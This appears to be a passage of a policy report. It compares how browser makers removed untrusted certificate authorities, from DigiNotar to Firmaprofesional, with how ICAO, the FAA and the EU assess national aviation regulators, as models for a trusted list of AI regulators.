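In *Remove the exemptions for the Staat der Nederlanden root*, Mozilla developer gerv reported that the exemption covered only one of the state's two root certificates, so Firefox was blocking some municipal websites by mistake. His colleagues widened the exemption, but some of the people working on Firefox were uneasy about it. A note in the program code explained it with the words "By request of the Dutch government", and one reviewer objected that this implied Mozilla had yielded to government pressure. Another commenter called the exemption a "revolving door" for DigiNotar.

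The first reviewer also proposed that the state certify that DigiNotar's part of the scheme was good. If that turned out to be wrong, Mozilla would have grounds to stop trusting the state's own root. This risk would have given the government a strong reason to check DigiNotar before vouching for it.

Fox-IT gave DigiNotar and Govcert its first findings on Friday 2 September. The intruder had gained full administrative rights on the server that issued the state certificates. Fox-IT had found no false state certificate, and the server's logs seemed intact, but two serial numbers on it matched no known certificate. They might have come from a software fault, but Fox-IT couldn't rule out that they belonged to false certificates. The government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla dropped the exemption.

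The exemption ended because nobody could show that the intruder had not issued a false state certificate, although nobody ever showed that the intruder had. Hoogstraaten and colleagues later explained that the intruder could have backed up the records, issued certificates and then restored the backup, leaving no trace. A separate record of when staff inserted and removed each smartcard might have ruled out misuse of some of the keys, but DigiNotar had none. The investigators made an exception only for the part of DigiNotar that issued certificates for card payments in shops, because the company said that part's smartcard had been in a vault throughout.

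A cut-off date would have been less disruptive, since customers could have kept certificates issued before the break-in. Firefox's first update partly did this by letting users click past the warning for certificates dated before July, but not for later ones. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz thought the dates were probably reliable. Hoogstraaten and colleagues disagreed, because DigiNotar's software might have let the intruder copy the dates of genuine certificates along with their serial numbers.

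Removing DigiNotar's root certificate also wasn't enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla has distrust for DigiNotar certificates* reported that Firefox could still accept DigiNotar's certificates if another authority had cross-signed them, so Mozilla had to block the company's lower-level certificates by name.

### Moving the Dutch state to other issuers

At about one in the morning on Saturday 3 September, the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar and had taken over running its certificate systems. VASCO's board had agreed by telephone. According to the inspectorate, ministers hoped the takeover would stop browser makers from rejecting every Dutch state certificate, including those from other issuers. Dirkx called the takeover a leap in the dark legally, but the right move in hindsight.

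Donner told citizens not to log in to government websites until new certificates were in place, according to Computerwoche's *Hackers steal SSL certificates for CIA, MI6, Mossad*. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* relayed a report that the government was in effect sending people back to pen and paper. By 6 September, the government had said that DigiD, the national login for public services, was safe to use again.

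Officials worried most about automatic links between computers, which may fail where a person could read a warning and telephone instead. Tens of thousands of DigiNotar certificates were in use, and the government had no list of which public bodies used the state certificates or for what. The vehicle authority lost contact with post offices, and the chambers of commerce had trouble issuing export documents electronically. The tax authority promised not to penalise people who missed deadlines because of the incident.

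Microsoft was planning an update for Tuesday 6 September that would make Windows reject all of DigiNotar's certificates. According to the inspectorate, officials feared that they would damage public trust if they called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, but that calling them unsafe might itself cause the disruption. They asked Microsoft to wait. Microsoft worried about falling behind other companies, but agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands for a week. It then declined to issue a joint press release because it didn't want to look as if a government was steering its security decisions. During that week, many Dutch computers presumably went on accepting certificates that the Dutch government had publicly said it no longer trusted.

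The government left each organisation to find a new issuer, and the remaining issuers served customers in order of arrival. Lawyers alone had about 13,000 certificates to replace. Seven teams of specialists helped municipalities. Even so, about 29 per cent of the smaller municipalities still weren't ready on 12 September, the day before Windows was due to install the update automatically. Some organisations, including the tax authority, blocked the update by hand to gain time.

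Different parts of the state also hindered one another. The interior ministry wanted an orderly migration, but OPTA, the regulator for qualified certificates, ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, which obliged the company to revoke all its qualified certificates. Affected organisations, including some public bodies, took OPTA to court. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, and the qualified and state certificates finally stopped being valid on 28 September.

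The inspectorate judged that the government's crisis organisation had worked effectively, and Dirkx found no great damage to the continuity of services. He credited some of this to luck, since the bad news arrived on a Friday, which gave officials a weekend to prepare, and many of them had recently taken part in a cyber exercise. It also helped that other companies sold the same kinds of certificate. If a list keeper removed country B's AI regulator, B's developers would probably have no second regulator at home.

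### What the auditors and supervisors missed

An independent firm had audited DigiNotar every year against European standards. The last report dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in, and the company still displayed its certificate of compliance on its website after the scandal broke. Dirkx found that the state's supervisors relied heavily on the auditor but paid little attention to whether it tested the technical systems or mainly reviewed management procedures. Auditors never arrived unannounced. OPTA normally asked for each year's report around August and hadn't yet requested the latest one.

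The ministry responsible for the state certificates assumed that DigiNotar kept the systems for those certificates separate from the rest. It trusted the auditor, whom an accreditation body had approved, and browser makers in turn trusted the ministry's side of government. Each relied on someone else to have checked. In 2012 the Dutch Safety Board found that the heads of public bodies were far too remote from digital security to direct it properly, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable.

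The government was DigiNotar's customer and supervisor, and it also vouched for the company to the browser makers. As a customer, it needed the certificates to keep working, so it had a reason to accept good news about them. There is no sign that it lied, and it reversed its position within hours of Fox-IT's briefing. But because it had poor information, it obtained an exemption for a few days that a dishonest government would also have wanted.

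### A small firm and a theft

Removing DigiNotar caused serious trouble in the Netherlands but little elsewhere, because the company was small. Once the break-in was public, nobody involved had much reason to defend the false certificates. VASCO later complained to Computable that it was a victim too. DigiNotar itself called in Fox-IT, which copied the disks of 265 computer systems. The Dutch government published Fox-IT's findings.

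Even with that access, the investigators couldn't list every false certificate. A state that deliberately licensed an unsafe training run would be unlikely to let outsiders copy its regulator's disks, and it could keep vouching for the licence even after evidence suggested the run was unsafe. The Dutch government never offered a second assurance, so Mozilla did not restore trust on the basis of one. Issuers that stay in business and dispute the charges are harder for a list keeper to deal with. Some did this when browser makers removed them for repeatedly breaking the rules, and those removals took much longer.

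## How do browser makers remove issuers that break the rules?

Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days because it had hidden a break-in and attackers were already using its certificates. Most later removals have been slower, and several involved no known attack. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each make these decisions through a root programme, the rules and staff a browser or operating-system maker uses to choose which certificate authorities its software will trust. The programmes rely on much of the same evidence, but each keeps its own list.

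### Getting onto the list and staying there

To have its certificates trusted in Chrome, a certificate authority applies through the Common CA Database, which several root programmes share. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires the authority to have generated its root key within the past five years and to show at least one complete audit, which should cover at least 180 days. The authority must also show that it can issue certificates automatically, using test certificates that it renews at least every 30 days. Mozilla sets similar conditions. It charges no fee and decides in public, but doesn't have to explain its decisions.

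After admission, an issuer needs a full audit every year, with no gaps, until it destroys the key or the browser maker drops it. In the DigiNotar case, the Dutch state's supervisors had paid little attention to what the auditor tested. Version 3.1 of Mozilla's policy, in force since July 2026, is meant to prevent that. For audit periods that begin in July 2027 or later, each issuer of website certificates must obtain a second, more detailed report on which tests the auditor ran, when, and with what results. The report can stay confidential, but Mozilla can require the issuer to provide a copy within 30 days, and the issuer may not sign an audit contract that would prevent this. An AI regulator could hardly publish what it knows about dangerous capabilities, but it could give a list keeper a similar confidential report on how it tests.

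Any failure to follow the rules counts as an incident, which the issuer must report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, "regardless of perceived impact". The issuer has to explain the cause, count the affected certificates and promise repairs by certain dates. Outsiders can post questions. If the issuer misses a deadline for a required step, such as revoking the bad certificates, it must file another report. These reports build up a public record of what each issuer promised and whether it did what it promised.

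Google weighs that record under a general rule that an issuer must offer Chrome's users value that "exceeds the risk" of keeping it. The policy has no formula for this, and Google decides "at its sole discretion". Value depends mainly on use, including how many of the issuer's certificates are live on the internet and how far Chrome relies on them, so a large issuer has more value to set against its failures. By the same measure, the AI regulator with the most developers to license would be the hardest to remove.

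Mozilla likewise reserves the right to remove an issuer "at any time and for any reason". Anyone who objects can appeal to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders, whose decision is final. Neither company has to go to court first, though EU law now limits what browsers may do to some European issuers.

The current rules also cover cross-signing, which could let a removed issuer back in through another issuer's signature. Google's policy requires an issuer to give three weeks' notice and get Google's express approval before it signs a certificate for an authority that Chrome doesn't list or that somebody else operates. Both policies make the owner of a root key responsible for everything signed beneath it.

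### The tools

The most drastic option is full removal, in which the browser maker deletes the issuer's root certificate. The browser then shows a warning on every website that depends on that certificate until the site's owner finds another issuer. In a comment under Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in one ANSSI Certificate* (2013), Daniel Veditz, who worked on Firefox's security, called this step "destructive enough that you don't want to make a mistake".

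When a browser maker sets a cut-off date for an issuer, the browser refuses certificates issued after that date but accepts earlier ones until they expire. Websites can therefore switch issuers when they would have renewed anyway. Google deletes the issuer's root certificate once no valid earlier certificates remain.

A cut-off date works only if the browser can tell when the issuer signed a certificate. Issuers can backdate certificates, so Chrome now relies on dates from Certificate Transparency logs, which are public registers of certificates. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer sends a draft to a log, which returns a signed timestamp to be included with the certificate. Since 15 June 2026 Google has required issuers to log every website certificate before issuing it.

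Suppose an issuer's cut-off is 31 July, and it signs a certificate on 10 August but dates it 20 July. The log stamps the draft on 10 August, so Chrome refuses the certificate despite the earlier date. If a certificate has several timestamps, Chrome uses the earliest, so a single dishonest log operator could help an issuer cheat by backdating one. But operators have to publish what they stamp, normally within a day, so an entry stamped in July that first appeared in August would expose the backdating.

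The logs can't stop a website from getting a new certificate on the last permitted day and using it until it expires. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) acknowledged this possibility when it announced two removals. Website certificates lasted about a year at the time, so the customer gained a year at most. In AI licensing, a developer that heard about a cut-off in advance could apply before it took effect for a licence to train the model that worried the list keeper.

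Browser makers can also restrict an issuer to certain domains. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) reserved the right to accept an issuer's certificates only for addresses with particular endings, such as .fr, even if the certificates contain no such limit. Similarly, a trusted-issuer list could limit what an AI regulator may license, perhaps to training runs in its own country.

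An issuer that has lost trust may be able to apply again, usually from the beginning and sometimes with extra conditions. In the meantime it has a reason to follow the rules, because the browser maker could also stop trusting its older certificates. When Google set a cut-off for two issuers in 2025, Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warned that further violations could lead to earlier full removal or to domain restrictions.

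These measures change only the browser's default settings. A company can install a distrusted root certificate on its own computers, and Chrome will then accept it there.

### France, India and China

Between 2013 and 2015, certificate authorities run by or linked to three governments were responsible for false certificates for Google's websites, and browser makers treated each authority differently.

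The French case began on 3 December 2013, when Google learned of an unauthorised certificate that led back to ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. An authority beneath ANSSI had put an intermediate certificate into a device that inspected encrypted traffic on a private network. An intermediate certificate can sign others, and this one could do so for any website. According to Google's *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013), ANSSI found that the inspection broke its procedures, though people on the network knew about it. Chrome blocked the intermediate certificate immediately. On 12 December Google decided that Chrome would accept ANSSI's certificates only for sites ending in .fr or one of the 12 endings used by French overseas territories.

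Mozilla considered a stricter limit, proposed by the developer cviecco in *Hard code ANSSI(DCISS) to french gov dns space*, that would have allowed only addresses ending in gouv.fr. But French courts, universities and the parliament use other addresses, and ANSSI asked for the same list Google used, which Mozilla then adopted. This restriction protected foreigners better than the French, because ANSSI could no longer sign for google.com but could still sign for google.fr.

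Some people thought this too lenient. On Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, one critic demanded that Mozilla exclude ANSSI altogether, because Mozilla had warned issuers in 2012 that it might remove them for this practice, and because ANSSI's latest audit on file seemed to date from 2011. The critic wrote that the same thing would otherwise keep happening. It happened again fifteen months later under a different issuer, although nobody can know whether removing ANSSI would have prevented it.

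On 2 July 2014 Google learned of false certificates from India's National Informatics Centre, which held intermediate certificates under the country's Controller of Certifying Authorities. The Controller revoked the centre's intermediates the next day. On 8 July it reported that somebody had compromised the centre's issuing process and that only four certificates were false, but Google already knew of others. Google's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2014) concluded that the scope of the breach was unknown, and Google restricted the Controller's certificates to seven Indian domains, including those of the government, the universities and the central bank.

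Nobody could list DigiNotar's false certificates either, and Mozilla gave that as a reason for removing the issuer completely. The Indian Controller remained partly trusted, probably in part because its customers were easy to separate from everyone else. A domain restriction suits a national issuer whose customers' sites fall under a few domains, but a commercial issuer's customers could use any domain.

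The Indian case also shows how much the lists differed. Microsoft trusted the Controller, and so did Chrome on Windows, which then used Microsoft's list. Mozilla had never admitted the Controller to its list, so Firefox was unaffected. The Controller was applying to join when the breach came to light, and one commenter on Mozilla's Bugzilla proposed closing the application. A later application was still open in late 2024.

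Wilson (2014) argued in *In the Wake of Unauthorized Certificate Issuance by the Indian CA NIC* that government issuers could still be trusted if they followed the same rules as commercial ones. That principle became harder to apply in March 2015, when the issuer in question was CNNIC, a non-profit organisation under the Cyberspace Administration of China.

CNNIC had given an Egyptian company, MCS, an intermediate certificate that could be used to sign certificates for any website. It was a test certificate, valid for 23 days, and the contract allowed MCS to use it only for its own domains. MCS said CNNIC gave it no instructions for storing the key, so it put the key on what it considered its most secure machine. This was a firewall that could intercept encrypted traffic, and when somebody on the company's network went online, it automatically produced false certificates for Google and other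 sites.

Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) found that CNNIC had broken both Mozilla's rules and its own published rules, which didn't provide for giving such certificates to outsiders. CNNIC had told Mozilla in 2012 that it never did so, and in 2013 it acknowledged in writing that deliberate violations could lead to its removal. These statements didn't prevent the violations, but CNNIC couldn't claim ignorance after making them.

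An audit might well have missed the certificate. The common rules required issuers to check a sample of only 3 per cent of their certificates each quarter, or one certificate if that was more. This certificate would also have expired by the time of the audit, so many auditors might have let it pass even if they had seen it. A national AI regulator would probably issue few enough licences for auditors to check them all.

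Mozilla debated its response in public. *Consequences of mis-issuance under CNNIC* (Barnes, 2015) opened the debate and recalled the French case. A matching penalty would have restricted CNNIC to Chinese addresses. Mozilla instead refused all certificates that CNNIC dated on or after 1 April 2015, and CNNIC would have to apply again from the beginning to lift the restriction. Google went further, announcing that it would drop CNNIC's roots, although Langley (2015) wrote that neither Google nor CNNIC believed there were any more false certificates. Chrome would use a public list to keep accepting CNNIC's existing certificates for a limited time.

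CNNIC could defeat the cut-off by backdating certificates, so Mozilla said in *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* (2015) that it would ask CNNIC for a full list of its valid certificates and publish it. If anyone then found a certificate dated before the cut-off that wasn't on the list, Mozilla could take further action. Mozilla later built a list of approved older certificates into its software, so the software no longer had to rely on the date the issuer gave.

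Wang (2015), the head of the Chinese issuer WoSign, wrote that browsers should treat Western and Chinese authorities alike, and pointed out that Comodo and the Turkish issuer TurkTrust had also signed false certificates for Google but, unlike CNNIC, had kept their roots. Mozilla's analysis suggests reasons other than nationality for CNNIC's harsher punishment. TurkTrust had issued its intermediate certificates by mistake, and ANSSI had issued its own to another part of the French state, while CNNIC had deliberately given one to an outside company without any checks.

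The comparison with Trustwave, a commercial issuer, is more awkward. In 2012 Trustwave admitted that it had knowingly sold certificates for intercepting traffic, and Mozilla only blocked the certificates. Mozilla did not make clear until afterwards that it would not tolerate this, so CNNIC had a warning that Trustwave did not. The timing explains much of the difference in treatment, though four cases are too few to rule out bias. Wang replied that Mozilla's analysis was clear.

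All three government cases involved Google's own domains. Chrome checked certificates for Google's sites more strictly than those for other sites, which is also how it exposed DigiNotar. False certificates for a small bank or a newspaper could have gone unnoticed, and this was Google's main argument for public logs. An AI licensing scheme that relied on chance discoveries by one well-equipped company could likewise miss violations that didn't affect that company.

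### WoSign and the false dates

In 2016 Wang's own company, WoSign, came under investigation. From 1 January that year, the industry banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing method of computing fingerprints, because attackers might soon be able to forge them. Some customers still had old equipment that could handle only SHA-1. Mozilla concluded that WoSign had kept issuing SHA-1 certificates after the deadline and backdated them to December 2015. It also found that WoSign had bought StartCom, an Israeli issuer, without disclosing the purchase.

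Mozilla and Google set a cut-off of 21 October 2016 for both companies, but enforcing it by the date on each certificate meant relying on a company they had just caught writing false dates. Mozilla threatened to remove all of both companies' roots permanently if it found more backdating, but that could deter only backdating that somebody was likely to notice.

When Apple blocked a WoSign intermediate, it continued to accept only those existing certificates that had appeared in public logs by 19 September 2016. WoSign couldn't get around this by backdating new certificates, because it couldn't add them to an earlier state of the logs. Chrome later adopted log timestamps for its own cut-off dates. In 2017 Google dropped the remaining exceptions for WoSign and StartCom and rejected all of their certificates.

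### Symantec, which was too large to drop at once

Symantec, an American security company, was one of the world's largest certificate authorities. In March 2017 Google's engineers reported that it had failed to supervise partners that could issue certificates in its name. They first investigated 127 certificates, but eventually questioned at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec disputed the 30,000 figure and said that no one had been harmed.

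Symantec accounted for more than 30 per cent of valid website certificates in early 2015, according to Google. Its share of certificate checks in Firefox's usage data was 42 per cent, a measure that counts busy sites more heavily. Removing Symantec immediately would have triggered warnings on a large part of the web, and users who see warnings everywhere learn to ignore them.

Google and Mozilla removed Symantec in stages. From 1 December 2017, new certificates under Symantec's brands had to come from systems run by another authority. In April 2018 Chrome began to reject certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it rejected the remaining certificates from the old systems. Chrome rejected the oldest certificates first because Google had required Symantec to log its certificates publicly only from June 2016, so outsiders knew less about the earlier ones. The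 process took about 19 months from Google's first proposal to the final step.

A competitor, DigiCert, bought Symantec's certificate business in October 2017 and supplied the replacements. Even so, Mozilla postponed the last step of the removal from October to December 2018, because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites still hadn't replaced their Symantec certificates. Symantec's removal showed that browser makers could remove a very large issuer if they had time and another company could take over its customers, although ENISA had suggested in 2011 that some issuers were too large to fail. No competitor could buy the AI regulator of the country with the most AI developers and take over its work.

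### Removal without an attack

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established issuer. Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, based the case on Entrust's own incident reports, which showed repeated rule violations, some of them deliberate. Entrust had filed reports late or incomplete, failed to find the causes of its mistakes and broken promises to fix them. Google traced this pattern back more than six years. It did not accuse Entrust of a break-in or of intercepting traffic.

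Entrust had two chances to explain how it would improve. Google found the first plan inadequate and the second only superficially better, with promises that resembled earlier ones Entrust hadn't kept. Chrome briefly postponed its cut-off to 11 November 2024 to match a new version of the browser. Google encouraged Entrust to keep improving and left open the possibility of its return. The decision didn't bind the rest of Google. When somebody asked whether Gmail would still accept Entrust's certificates for company logos, Gmail's security staff said they were still considering it.

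Google gave much the same reasons in May 2025 when it set a cut-off of 31 July for Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. It told website owners to check for several issuer names, including that of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, so an American company's decision affected certificates issued in the name of a foreign government. Chrome on iPhones was exempt because Apple doesn't let Chrome use Google's list of trusted issuers there.

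Google publicly cited "patterns of concerning behavior" but gave few details. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a commentary by an industry practitioner, interprets this as repeated failure to find the real causes of problems, learn from them and keep promises. It lists common excuses, such as saying that a broken rule had nothing to do with security, or arguing during an incident that the rule should change.

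Browser makers care about harmless technical errors because they can't watch an issuer at work and must judge its competence by what they can see. An issuer that can't replace badly formatted certificates on time may not cope with a real break-in either. This inference is plausible, but the Entrust and Netlock cases don't test it, since nobody knows whether either issuer would have suffered an attack if Chrome had kept it. A list keeper for AI licences would have to make similar inferences from late reports and missed deadlines, and a government would surely object that these were only paperwork failures.

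The latest case involves an even more technical rule. Since June 2026 Chrome has required that a root used for websites serve no other purpose. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish issuer, also used its root for time stamps and smart cards. *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026) gives the company's own timeline. The company didn't reply when Google sent it a draft of the rule in November 2024. In March 2025 it confirmed that it understood the rule and would comply. It ignored a request for a progress report that May, then confirmed again in February 2026 that it would comply. It missed the 15 June deadline, and on 10 July Google told it that it was in breach and set a cut-off of 30 September.

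Firmaprofesional accepted the cut-off and decided to leave the browsers' lists altogether. By the end of August it had moved all new website certificates to DigiCert's systems, and 948 of its own certificates were still valid. It kept the seven offending intermediate certificates because revoking them would have interrupted its other services.

The common rules may require an issuer to revoke such certificates within seven days, and a critic responded on Bugzilla by asking whether an issuer could ignore this by agreeing to leave. The critic also asked Google whether it would consider the unresolved breach if the company or a successor applied again. In early September Firmaprofesional said it was reviewing the questions. The list keeper's main threat is removal, which does little to deter an issuer that no longer wants to be on the list. The same would apply to a country that had decided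 to leave an AI licensing scheme.

### How long it took, and who followed

| Issuer | Main reason | Measure | Notice before it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI (2013) | Interception on a private network | Restriction to 13 domain endings | Until a later browser version |
| India's Controller (2014) | Break-in of unknown extent | Restriction to seven domains in Chrome | Until a later browser version |
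| CNNIC (2015) | Unlimited certificate for an outside company | Cut-off date in Firefox, removal in Chrome with temporary exceptions | None in Firefox |
| WoSign (2016) | Backdating and an undisclosed purchase | Cut-off date, then full removal | None for new certificates |
| Symantec (2017) | Poor supervision of partners | Removal in stages | About 8 months for new certificates, 19 months for the last old ones |
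| Entrust (2024) | Repeated violations and broken promises | Cut-off date | 4½ months |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock (2025) | Repeated violations and broken promises | Cut-off date | 2 months |
| Firmaprofesional (2026) | Missed deadline for a technical rule | Cut-off date | Nearly 3 months |

Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from CNNIC and WoSign, whose violations it considered especially serious, without notice. Symantec clearly got more time because of its size, but its timetable isn't directly comparable with the later ones, because its customers had to replace certificates that hadn't yet expired, while Entrust's and Netlock's could keep theirs. Two months' notice is enough when customers don't have to replace certificates early.

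Issuers often had much longer warning before a decision than notice after it. Google cited six years of failures by Entrust, and Firmaprofesional had 20 months between the first draft of the rule and the notice of its breach. Waiting that long may be acceptable when most violations are formatting errors, but it would be dangerous if an AI regulator were approving training runs without tests, because a developer can finish a run within months.

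Browser makers usually reached similar conclusions but seldom took the same action at the same time. Google and Mozilla announced their decisions on CNNIC within about a day of each other but chose different measures. Mozilla followed Google on Entrust a month later, with a cut-off of 30 November 2024. They seem to have diverged on Netlock. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* still lists Netlock's main root for removal in April 2027, and only because Mozilla retires every website root after about 15 years. Website owners need their certificates to work in every major browser, so one large browser maker alone can end an issuer's website certificate business. No cloud provider alone has this power over a regulator, because a developer needs only one provider that accepts its licence.

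The age limit has a diplomatic advantage, because an old root drops off the list without anyone accusing its owner of anything. If AI regulators' listings expired every few years unless renewed, the list keeper could let a doubtful regulator's listing lapse instead of removing it.

No issuer whose new certificates browsers stopped trusting appears to have regained that trust for its own roots. Most found other ways to serve their customers or left the market. StartCom closed, and Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert. Entrust began reselling another authority's certificates, then sold its public certificate business to Sectigo. Because reselling is easy for a company, it has little reason to spend years earning back trust. A government would find it much harder to hand its licensing over to a foreign regulator, so it would have more reason to seek readmission, and the browser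 makers' record offers almost no guidance on how to grant it.

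## How do aviation and shipping judge a national regulator?

Aviation authorities have readmitted whole countries after banning them, whereas browser makers have almost no experience of reinstating an issuer they removed. The European Union lifted a twenty-year ban on Kyrgyzstan's airlines in June 2026, and Pakistan's national airline returned to Europe in January 2025 after four and a half years. Both readmissions depended largely on whether the country's regulator could do its job.

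Each country licenses its own airlines and pilots. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, other countries must recognise a pilot's licence only if the issuing country's requirements meet minimum international standards. The EU's rule for electronic signatures is different, because Portugal must accept a qualified Maltese certificate even if Portuguese officials distrust Malta's supervisor. Since recognition in aviation is conditional, someone has to check how well foreign regulators work. Trager and colleagues modelled their AI proposal partly on the bodies that do this for aviation and shipping.

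### What ICAO's auditors ask

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the minimum standards and has audited national regulators since 1999. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, auditors used a list of 790 questions between 2022 and 2024. The questions cover eight areas, including pilot licensing, the condition of aircraft and accident investigation.

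Each question also tests one of eight "critical elements" of oversight. A country needs an aviation law, detailed regulations, a properly funded authority, qualified staff, and technical guidance for those staff. The authority must also check applicants before licensing them, keep inspecting them afterwards, and make them fix any problems it finds.

The country has to show that it complies. If auditors can't get enough evidence on a question, they mark it "not satisfactory". The finding stays open until the country corrects every deficiency and ICAO checks the proof. ICAO can often check a new regulation from its headquarters, but it usually has to send people to see whether the country's inspectors do their work.

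A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. Suppose 90 of the 790 questions don't apply to a country because, for example, nobody there designs aircraft. If auditors are satisfied on 480 of the remaining 700, the country scores 480 ÷ 700, or 68.6 per cent, which is almost exactly the world average at the end of 2024.

Every question counts equally, so a country could make up for badly run pilot examinations with good aeronautical charts. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safe operations. It also has a procedure for urgent problems that doesn't depend on the score.

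ICAO defines a "significant safety concern" as a case where a country lets somebody use a licence or approval even though the minimum requirements aren't met, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. Most authentic but improper licences would fit that description if they were dangerous enough. ICAO can't ban an airline over such a concern, but its member states can see the concern and decide what to do.

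ICAO carried out about 36 audits in three years. At that rate, it would take about sixteen years to visit all 193 members, although ICAO gives priority to countries with more traffic or worse records. Ten audits or other visits were postponed during those three years. Six countries, including Somalia and Yemen, have never been audited.

Some of the audit questions are also open to dispute. ICAO's *GEUSR recommendation* describes an expert group's objection that certain questions rest only on recommended practices or guidance, which countries don't have to follow. The group didn't want auditors to treat advice as a requirement. An AI regulator that failed an audit would probably raise the same objection, because little of the science of testing frontier models is settled.

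### Good laws and weak enforcement

Countries have improved their laws and institutions more than their day-to-day supervision. Between 2014 and 2024, average scores for the first five elements, from aviation law to technical guidance, rose by 9.6 percentage points. Scores for licensing, inspection and fixing safety problems rose by 3.7 points on average. The score for fixing problems rose only from 55.1 to 57.1 per cent.

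ICAO found that about 40 per cent of countries had no working procedure for imposing increasingly tough penalties on airlines that didn't correct known faults in time. About 45 per cent did not ensure that their authorities could attract and keep enough qualified staff, partly because the industry pays better. AI regulators will have at least as much trouble competing with AI companies for staff.

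ICAO's overall score for a country averages its marks for having rules and for implementing them, though ICAO also calculates a separate figure for the three elements that concern implementation. A list keeper that looked only at the overall score could easily admit a regulator with excellent rules and hardly any inspectors. FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, rates a country's laws ("technical compliance") separately from their results ("effectiveness"), so a country can pass a model law and still get a poor rating for catching criminals.

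### America's two categories

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States or carry passengers under an American airline's flight number. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the agency uses ICAO's eight elements to judge a country's ability to oversee airlines, not the individual airlines. It places countries that meet ICAO's standards in Category 1 and those that don't in Category 2.

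The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), the list of ratings for April that year, put Bangladesh in Category 2, along with six small Caribbean states that share one aviation authority. Small countries might reasonably share an AI regulator too, but they would all lose their standing if it failed.

The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2, the lower rating, on 25 May 2021 after finding that the country's regulator fell short of ICAO's standards in several areas. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico, but they had to stop selling seats on Mexican partners' flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA restored Mexico to Category 1 on 14 September 2023.

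An airline that expected a downgrade could once have rushed to add routes before it took effect. The FAA now prevents this under a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). When it tells a regulator that its concerns are serious enough for a reassessment, the FAA immediately limits flights and shared flight numbers to their current levels. It also stops accepting that regulator's approvals under any bilateral safety agreement. The FAA says these limits give it some freedom from outside pressure to delay. A similar freeze in AI licensing would stop developers from rushing to apply for licences before a cut-off.

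The FAA also removes a country from its list after two years if none of the country's airlines serves the United States or shares flight numbers with an American airline, and the FAA isn't giving the country's regulator technical help. By then, the FAA considers its information about the regulator unreliable. An old Category 1 rating might falsely reassure passengers, and an old Category 2 rating might be unfair to a regulator that has since improved.

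### The EU Air Safety List

The European Union publishes a list of airlines banned from flying there. Suleiman (2026) reported that the list contained 154 airlines after its update of 9 June. According to The Bangladesh Monitor's *EU air safety list grows to 154 airlines*, 126 of them came from 16 countries whose regulators the EU considered inadequate. In most of those countries, the ban covers every airline that the regulator certifies. Most airlines on the list are therefore there because the EU distrusts the regulator that certified them.

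Before it bans an airline, the European Commission must disclose the essential facts behind the case. The airline can read the documents, comment in writing and speak before the EU Air Safety Committee, which represents the member states. The Commission's *EU Air Safety List* notes that a banned airline may still serve Europe with an aircraft and crew leased from an airline that isn't banned, and may paint the aircraft in its own colours. Entrust did something similar when it resold another authority's certificates.

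European inspectors also visit regulators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025) describes a five-day visit to Armenia in September 2025. The EU had banned all Armenian airlines in June 2020, and Armenia wanted the ban lifted. The inspectors looked at the regulator's records and then visited two airlines to see what its supervision had achieved.

The inspectors found that officials had filled in every box on some checklists without assessing key requirements. The officials had approved a trial of electronic flight documents without receiving essential information about the hardware, software or tests, and had used an aeroplane checklist to certify a helicopter company. The finished certificates did not show these failures, but the inspectors found them by comparing the checklists with the evidence behind them.

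Armenia's regulator later said it had resolved 31 of the inspectors' 58 observations. The Commission couldn't confirm this because the regulator had relied on its own judgement that the problems were solved. Many of the regulator's plans also described what had gone wrong without explaining why. The ban stayed in place, even though the Commission acknowledged clear progress and found the regulator's supervision of aircraft maintenance technically solid.

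Angola's regulator was less forthcoming. In June 2025 the Commission asked for details of its organisation and inspections, and received a reform plan instead. The Commission asked again in August and November, and got general information that didn't show whether the regulator was certifying airlines properly. In December the Commission still saw no grounds to extend its ban to the two Angolan airlines it had exempted. It invited the regulator to a meeting in February 2026, and TAAG, the main Angolan airline, was still exempt that June. The Commission may have had good reasons to wait, but other regulators could conclude that answering slowly has few consequences.

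Kyrgyzstan persuaded the EU to lift its ban on Kyrgyz airlines. In 2024 the Kyrgyz regulator had too few inspectors, and they also had administrative work to do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3137* (2024) found that the regulator hadn't inspected some airlines and maintenance companies at all. The EU then arranged technical help. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that the regulator suspended the certificates of five local airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to end the ban. The suspensions are better evidence than a new manual that the regulator will enforce its rules, because suspending certificates it has issued upsets people at home.

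### Pakistan's pilot licences

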